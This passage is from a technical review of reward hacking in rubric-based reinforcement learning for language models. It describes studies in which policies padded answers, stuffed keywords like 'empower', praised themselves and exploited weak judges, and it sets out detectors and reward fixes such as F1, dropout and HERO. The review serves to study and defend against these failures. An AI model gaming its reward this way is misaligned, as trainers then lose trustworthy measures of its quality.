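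A stronger training judge reduces the damage. In a comparison of all four runs, the weak judge led to a drop in the overall rating of 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the remaining decline, because they didn't retrain the policy with different weights. The imbalance is a plausible cause, since nothing else in the reward discouraged length.

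### When to stop training

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalization gap. To calculate it, they add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer, once with the rubric in view (ℓ_rubric) and once with only the prompt (ℓ_prompt):

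gap = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. If the average log-probabilities per token are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 0.74 times as likely without the rubric. A gap closer to zero means that the policy's writing without the rubric has become more like its writing with it.

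This works as a signal because the answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training. Before training, the panel gave them 0.75 in medicine, about twice the highest score the policy reached without the rubric under the weak judge. The policy could evidently write most of the required content and mainly lacked information about which content the rubric required. Learning to include that content brings the gap closer to zero, whereas learning phrases that earn credit only from a weak judge does not.

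Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, then levelled off or widened again, so it indicated when to stop, which the training reward never did. The benefit was modest. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's, while stopping when the training reward was highest gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below.

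The gap also doesn't reveal padding that the rubric rewards, because it is measured against the policy's own rubric-guided answers. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained policy when judging without the rubric.

### How quickly does a policy find a bias?

A real judge has many preferences at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment, CHERRL, that adds one known preference to the reward:

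reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The policy was Qwen3-4B. For each run, the team recorded the step at which the bonus had clearly begun to lift the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Planted preference | Instruction-following prompts | Health prompts |
|---|---|---|
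| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| A warm tone, such as reassuring phrases | not exploited | step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | step 478 | step 460 |
| A fixed structure | step 301 | not exploited |

In the instruction-following run with the word preference, the policy learned to stuff its answers with "empower". In the corresponding health run, it added closing phrases such as "feel free". As in *LongWriter-Zero*, the policy stuffed keywords even though the reward had no keyword list.

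How soon the policy exploited a feature depended on how strongly the feature was associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The three features that the policy exploited within about 120 steps had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. Training on the real task makes features of successful answers more common anyway, so the policy soon has plenty of chances to earn the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, and rarity also delays exploitation, as it did in Prime Intellect's runs. Still, good answers often mention the right topic in passing, so if a judge accepts such mentions, a policy should discover this early.

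Exploitation usually grew quickly once it started, except for the fixed structure. The 4B model produced that structure only 66% of the time when explicitly asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the outcome depended on the trigger. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the policy did not learn to use another trigger that worked only half the time.

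The harm in CHERRL varied with the planted preference. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted preference. Its score after training was 44.4 with a planted preference for particular words, still above the untrained score, and 36.1 with one for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an LLM agent that reads training logs to find when exploitation began. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and searches the steps in between. The best version found the exploitation in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimates differed from the recorded starting step by 20 steps on average. It cost about five cents per run. Two simpler monitors that checked samples at fixed intervals each missed the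 exploitation in three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A habit like vague coverage would probably also be harder to detect than the repeated use of "empower".

### Is a cheap judge good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters on medical, legal and financial rubrics, using 12 different judges. Three frontier models then graded the trained models with the same kind of rubric. The table shows results for the trained 8B model on a mixed set of HealthBench prompts. F1 combines the precision and recall of a judge's verdicts, measured against those of the frontier models.

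| Training judge | Judge's F1 | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |

Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, did almost as well as the much more expensive Grok 4.20. Across all subjects, policies trained with it as the judge averaged one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference models. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, and they didn't train a policy with any of the reference models.

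These findings conflict less with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than the titles suggest, partly because the training runs differed in length. The HealthBench runs with cheap judges ended after about 100 steps and 96,000 rollouts, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs had about a million rollouts. After 100 steps, the policies trained with their weak and strong judges had almost the same HealthBench scores, 0.255 and 0.266. The gap grew from 1.2 points to 3.9 by step 450. Someone who stopped the experiment at step 100 would reasonably have concluded that the weak judge was good enough.

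A cheap judge also isn't necessarily weak. Both studies included GPT-OSS-120B, which allows a rough comparison. On HealthBench, Gemma 4 26B agreed with the reference models three to five percentage points less often than GPT-OSS-120B did. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Mahmoud and colleagues' policy learned to exploit, was nine points behind GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and 16 in science. Gemma, the cheap judge that did so well, was therefore probably better than GPT-4o-mini.

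The two studies also measure different things. Plesner and colleagues' reference models can reveal a policy that fools its training judge, but because they grade with rubrics, they can't reveal one that satisfies the rubric with bloated answers. This may have happened on the legal and financial prompts, where the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000 limit, and between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off by the end of training. Plesner and colleagues note that they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking and can't tell useful detail from padding.

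Both studies use frontier models as the final graders, which is a weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger reference model.

The studies disagree about how much a judge's accuracy matters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the better policy to the more accurate judge, but they compared only two judges, which differ in many other ways. Plesner and colleagues compared 12 judges and found that accuracy was a poor guide to how well the policy turned out. Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, yet training with Qwen3 8B ruined the policy, and they couldn't determine why. Gupta and Joshi's survey offers the most convincing general explanation, which is that the harm depends less on how often a judge is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to trigger its errors. A test on a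 fixed set of answers measures only how often the judge is wrong.

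## Which changes to the reward reduce these failures, and what do they cost?

Padding, wrong credit from a judge and rejected paraphrases have different causes, so no single change to the reward fixes all of them. Padding is the easiest to address, by scoring the rest of the answer as well as the key points.

### Making extra statements cost something

Suppose a reference has K key points and an answer makes N separate statements, c of which each match a different key point. Recall is R = c/K and precision is P = c/N. Averaging the two would do little to discourage padding. An answer that makes all three ice points among 60 statements has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05, which average to 0.53.

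The harmonic mean, usually called F1, stays much closer to the lower number. Its reciprocal is the average of the two reciprocals:

1/F1 = ½ × (1/P + 1/R) = ½ × (N/c + K/c) = (N + K)/(2c)

so

F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2c/(N + K)

The 60-statement answer now gets 6/63, or about 0.10. The radiology reward for matching medical terms used the same formula.

| Answer to the ice question | What the check counts | Recall | Precision | F1 |
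|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 statements, 3 matches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Honest, omits structure | 2 statements, 2 matches | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Complete, plus six wrong or irrelevant claims | 9 statements, 3 matches | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Complete, plus a correct point about displacement | 4 statements, 3 matches | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Bare keyword list | 5 keywords, 5 matches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

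Switching from recall to F1 moves the honest answer that omits structure above the padded one. But F1 doesn't penalize the bare keyword list, which has perfect precision because it contains only rewarded words. The false answer that negates all three key points also keeps its full score if the check compares keywords, so a check on meaning is needed to catch these two answers.

F1 also discourages guessing less than it seems to. Adding a statement that matches a new key point with probability p changes the expected score from 2c/(N + K) to 2(c + p)/(N + K + 1). The score rises whenever p is greater than c/(N + K), which is half the current F1. The threshold is therefore 40% for a policy with an F1 of 0.80, but only 10% for one at 0.20. Early in training, or on hard prompts, listing possibilities can still raise the expected score.

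The displacement answer in the table shows the main drawback. It is better than the complete answer for many readers, but it loses 0.14 because the reference doesn't mention displacement. Trainers can avoid this by defining precision as the share of statements that some source supports, instead of the share that match the reference. But then a true, irrelevant statement no longer lowers the reward, so they need to add a reward term for relevance.

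*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a long answer a reward of 1 only if the reference material supports every claim, and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts penalties for bad formatting and poor information density. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with three claims earns the 1 about 86% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims about 36% of the time. Such a reward leaves little room for padding, but it also makes it safer for the model to make fewer claims.

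*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) starts from a similar all-or-nothing check, in which one unsupported or contradictory sentence reduces the grounding reward to 0. To encourage fuller answers, it adds a reward for covering a list of required and optional points. Optional points earn credit only if the answer includes all the required ones. For the ice question, density could be required and displacement optional. This handles useful extras better than F1 does, as long as the list includes them.

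### Precision and length penalties in training

A good measure of answers can be a bad reward, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained models to compare two answers, critique them and choose the better one. Part of the reward came from the overlap between the model's critiques and a person's critiques of the same pair.

The team first tested several overlap measures on 49 examples where they had labelled the model's critique as sound or not. With Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, recall of the human critiques agreed with the label in 46 cases, F1 in 42 and precision in 39. But when they trained on recall, the model learned to write far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

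The revised reward used F1 and compared only the main arguments. In long runs, the model learned to game this reward too by repeating identical critiques. Its critique reward rose, but it chose the better answer less often.

F1 may have failed to prevent this because repeating correct points can raise precision. Suppose an answer about ice makes two of the three key points and two false claims, so its precision is 0.50, its recall 0.67 and its F1 0.57. If it states each correct point four times and the check counts every copy, precision becomes 8/10 and F1 rises to 0.73. Merging duplicates before counting would remove the gain. Wang and colleagues instead told the judge to look for repeated arguments before scoring. They give no figures for either episode, so it is unclear how well the instruction worked.

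A length penalty is a cruder alternative because it doesn't require identifying which statements are superfluous. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one while training a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The reward compares the model's emotion words with a reference list, using emotion wheels (charts that arrange emotions by similarity) to group related words. Synonyms don't affect the score, but each additional word is another chance of a match, so the model began listing many emotions.

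The team multiplied the reward by one of three penalties. If the policy gives n words and the reference has m, each penalty is 1 when n is at most m. The table shows the penalties for larger n with a three-word reference, along with the trained model's score on a test of open-ended emotion recognition.

| Penalty | 4 words | 6 words | 12 words | Test score | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
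| 1/(n − m + 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| m/n | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| log m / log n | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.39 | – |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the test score by less than a point. That loss may not be real, because the test uses the same kind of score that rewards long lists. Lian and colleagues advise against the strictest penalty because it degraded the reward during training. The other two showed no meaningful difference in repeated runs.

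The logarithmic penalty, which they describe as the loosest, reduces the reward to 0 for any answer longer than one word when the reference is a single word, because log 1 = 0. More generally, tying a penalty to the reference's length means assuming that the reference is as long as a good answer should be. That assumption is reasonable for a list of emotions but less so for an explanation.

Another option is to directly reward similarity to the reference. *OpenREAD* (2025), on models for autonomous driving, adds embedding similarity to a judge's score to discourage redundant reasoning. The similarity score also rises when the phrasing and sentence length resemble the reference's, so it partly restores the penalty on paraphrase that the judge was meant to remove.

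The best evidence that rewarding coverage together with precision can help comes from search. *PROGRESS* (Paul, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions that take several searches, such as which record label is responsible for the performer of a given song. A 72-billion-parameter model first lists the essential searches for each question. During training, a judge matches the smaller model's searches to that list. The reward is the F1 score of this match, with a weight of 0.2, plus rewards for a correct final answer and the right format.

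The judge requires a match in both meaning and detail, so pasting the whole question into the search engine earns no coverage, even though the question relates to every item on the list. A judge of key points could apply the same rule to reject a broad statement such as "Ice floats because of its density."

On three sets of multi-step questions, the policy answered 30.2% correctly on average, compared with 28.6% for the same method without the coverage reward. When training used only multi-step questions, the figures were 31.3% and 27.0%. In a separate check by three judges, the share of questions whose searches covered everything needed rose from 29.8% to 40.6% on one set and from 18.1% to 24.9% on another. These comparisons support rewarding coverage, but they don't isolate the effect of precision. The exact check of the final answer also limits what the policy can gain by gaming the search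 reward, but open-ended explanations have no such check.

### Dropping criteria at random

Precision doesn't help when a judge gives credit for a vague statement, because the statement then counts as a match in both halves of F1. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the judge as it is and change which criteria it can reward. At each training step, they remove a random share f of the criteria from each prompt's rubric, always keeping at least three:

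reward = Σ_k m_k w_k s_k / Σ_k m_k w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, s_k is the judge's verdict (1 or 0), and m_k is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 otherwise. All the rollouts for a prompt share the same selection of criteria, since otherwise GRPO would compare rewards computed from different criteria. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

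On average, dropout only scales every rollout's advantage by the same factor, 1 − f, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But it makes an advantage less reliable when it depends on few criteria. If each criterion is independently dropped half the time, a rollout whose lead depends on one criterion loses that lead on half of the steps. A lead that comes equally from four criteria disappears completely only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less steady reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

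They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to benchmark prompts whose criteria the policy had never trained on. The gap is the difference between the two judges' scores. They also measured overclaiming, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects.

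Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. If the stronger judge were just harsher by a constant amount, the two scores would rise and fall together. They could still move in opposite directions if the stronger judge's errors changed with the policy's style. Except for the peak, the next table gives averages for the 8B models between steps 400 and 600.

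| Subject and dropout | Stronger judge, peak | Stronger judge, steps 400–600 | Gap | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Science, about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

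Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science model lost 16.4 points between its peak near step 200 and step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would give a better model, at 67.5, than using dropout and continuing to train. Dropout is therefore more useful for limiting the loss when training runs too long than as a reason to train longer.

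The gains in medicine are also close to the variation between runs. Almost every setting had a single run, but the 4B medical model with 50% dropout had two, which scored 26.2 and 23.1. The paper's main table uses the higher score, a gain of 3.0 points over the 23.2 without dropout, but the other run shows no gain. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes and with both shares of dropped criteria.

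Dropping about 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a score of 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of a good answer. Short lists have this problem even before any criteria are dropped. The training rubrics averaged almost 30 criteria, but the ice reference has three key points, and dropout would remove none of them because the rule is to keep at least three.

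Overlapping criteria also weaken the method, because when one is dropped, another can still reward the same trick. If three criteria check the same thing, dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops the whole group. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout with the stronger judge, across both subjects and all three model sizes. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B medical model and is measured against the lower of the two ordinary dropout runs. In the earlier pair of runs for that model, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

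Neither version changes what a criterion requires. A medical rubric in Yang and colleagues' paper requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses each of two names for the same elbow injury. Dropout rewards this kind of stuffing less often, but removing those criteria would end the reward for it.

### Combining a strict check with a lenient one

A natural fix is to combine a strict check, which rejects correct paraphrases, with a lenient one, which accepts wrong answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and no wrong ones. A learned reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

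Their method, HERO, lets the rule decide the broad level of the reward and the reward model decide the details. It first sorts a prompt's rollouts into those the rule accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, let z be a rollout's position between the lowest reward-model score (0) and the highest (1). Then

reward = 1 − β + 2βz, if the rule accepts the rollout

reward = −α + 2αz, if the rule rejects it

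With α and β both at 0.05, accepted rollouts get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05. The reward model can't lift a rejected rollout above an accepted one, but it can rank the rollouts when the rule accepts or rejects them all. HERO also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely.

The table shows average accuracy for a four-billion-parameter model, by the type of problem in training and in testing.

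| Training and test problems | Reward model | Rule | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on easy to check, tested on easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Trained on easy to check, tested on hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Trained on hard to check, tested on easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Trained on hard to check, tested on hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every row, but it led the next best method by only 1.7 and 2.3 points when trained on hard-to-check problems, compared with 3.7 and 9.2 when trained on easy-to-check ones. Key points are more like the hard-to-check problems. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference, so the main extra requirement is running a fairly small second model alongside the policy.

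The formula also does little for a correct paraphrase that the rule rejects if the rule accepts the rest of the group. Suppose the rule accepts the other three of four rollouts. The paraphrase is then the only one in its set, so its z is 0 and its reward is −0.05. If the other three get 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, the paraphrase's advantage under the standard GRPO formula is −1.73, the same as with the rule alone. HERO helps correct answers mainly when the rule rejects the entire group, because the reward model can then score the best of them higher. But in such a group, dividing by the standard deviation turns even a reward range of 0.1 into full-sized advantages, so the reward model's biases also have their full effect.

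Tao and colleagues leave applications outside mathematics to future work. Their design depends on a rule that is nearly always right when it accepts an answer, and a keyword match is not that reliable. The false statement "Ice is not less dense than water" would pass a keyword rule and get a reward of at least 0.95, while a correct paraphrase that fails the rule would get at most 0.05. The design might carry over to names, dates and quantities, where a matching string is strong evidence that the answer is correct. For explanations, it would probably make the keyword check's mistakes harder to correct.

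*SearchArt* (2026), which trains search agents, checks answers in an order that is fairer to paraphrases. A rule first accepts the answer or returns no verdict, and if there is no verdict, a judge gives a score between 0 and 1. A paraphrase, another name for the same thing or an answer in another language can therefore earn full credit. TinyV's second check of rejected mathematics answers works in much the same way. For key points, though, a keyword match also needs checking, because the answer may deny the point. A judge would then have to look at nearly everything, so the rule would save few judge calls. A small entailment model might check the matches with less compute, but this suggestion is untested.

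Yao and colleagues add the two kinds of check in the version of their image reward that uses a judge. The keyword term is worth up to 3 points, and the judge adds 1 for a response grounded in the image, adds 0.25 for a partly grounded one and subtracts 1 for an ungrounded one. The keyword term exceeds 1 once a response contains more than a ninth of the reference's words, so an ungrounded response can still score above zero on these two terms combined. To ensure that wrong content never earns coverage credit, the trainers need to multiply the terms or cancel the credit for any key point that the answer contradicts.

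The checklist reward KLCF comes close to this, because a contradicted fact lowers both its recall and its precision. A stricter version might give each key point 1 if the answer makes it, 0 if it is missing and −1 if the answer contradicts it. The false ice answer would then score −1, and an answer that left the point out would score 0. However, the policy might learn to leave out points it is unsure of. A judge that mistook a correct paraphrase for a contradiction would also lower the score by 2, compared with 1 if it marked the point as missing.

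### Making the check less sensitive to wording

Trainers can also try to handle paraphrase better by changing the data that the check uses. RLVRR does this for keywords by using multiple references, but the gain was small. Asking a model to reword each reference with as little overlap as possible might add more variety, and would cost well under a tenth of a cent per reference at RLVRR's prices. Nobody seems to have trained a model on a keyword reward built this way.

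For learned reward models, *reWordBench* adds a paraphrase ỹ of each training answer y and minimises

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α × (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

where x is the prompt, RM is the model's score, s is the target score and α sets how much consistency matters. The second term penalises the model for scoring the two wordings differently. Reward models trained this way also became more robust to other changes that they had not seen in training.

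*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compares this kind of training with averaging, in models that watch a robot and score its progress on a written instruction. Averaging the scores over five rewordings of an instruction reduced both errors and inconsistency, but some inconsistency remained, and each score needed several queries. Training one model to give similar scores to all the wordings also reduced both, with no extra queries during use.

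A trainer could average a judge's verdicts over several wordings of a key point, but six wordings would take about six times as much computation to judge. *reWordBench* rewords the answer, while the robot study rewords the instruction. Both methods depend on the rewordings keeping the same meaning. A model trained to treat "less dense" and "has a different density" alike would learn the leniency that policies exploit.

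### A test to run before and during training

Most of these weaknesses can be found before training. A practitioner could write several deliberately good and bad answers to each of about 100 prompts and score them with the complete reward, including any style and length terms. Testing only ordinary answers isn't enough, as the critique example shows. The same caution applies to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), in which a mix of rubric scores, an overall rating and programmed checks ranked existing answers better than the judges did alone.

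| Test answer | Desired result | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare list of keywords | Scores below an honest partial answer | Worked scores; policies stuffed words in related experiments |
| Every key point negated | Scores near 0 | Inference from how the checks work |
| Good answer plus irrelevant claims | Scores below the same answer without them | Observed in training on recall and on rubrics |
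| Vague answer that names each topic | Scores below a specific partial answer | Observed errors of judges in training |
| Good answer with each point repeated | Gains nothing from the repetition | Observed in training on F1 |
| Correct answer in other words | Scores about the same as the original | Measured for short answers; inference for key points |

A language model can write most of these paraphrases. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to reword answers while keeping the meaning and sharing as few words as possible with the original. People checked 40 of the rewordings and found 39 valid. The exception was an answer that had to be one particular name, so paraphrase tests should not reword such key points. People should also check the paraphrases for omitted details, because a judge is right to refuse credit for an incomplete one.

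Under GRPO, rankings matter more than absolute scores, so the most useful figure is the share of prompts on which a bad answer scores at least as high as the honest partial one. With 100 prompts, a failure rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish a rare fault from a common one. If paraphrases score lower than the original on most prompts, the trainers could try a judge or more varied references. If vague answers outscore the honest partial one, they need narrower key points or a stricter judge.

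Passing this test doesn't make a reward safe, because a policy can find tricks that nobody thought of. It makes sense to save a checkpoint about every 20 steps during training, as Yang and colleagues did, and have a stronger judge from another developer grade each checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts. If each step has 1,000 rollouts, grading 300 answers every 20 steps with a judge that costs 20 times as much adds 30% to the judging bill. If the stronger judge's score falls over several checkpoints while the training reward rises, the trainers should stop and go back to the best checkpoint. The self-internalization gap is a cheaper signal, but it misses padding that the rubric rewards.

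The stronger judge can miss that padding too if it uses the same rubric. So it should also compare each checkpoint's answers with the untrained model's without seeing the key points, and people should read a sample of the pairs. At each checkpoint, the trainers can rerun the keyword-list and paraphrase tests on the policy's own answers to see which of the reward's weaknesses it has learned to exploit.
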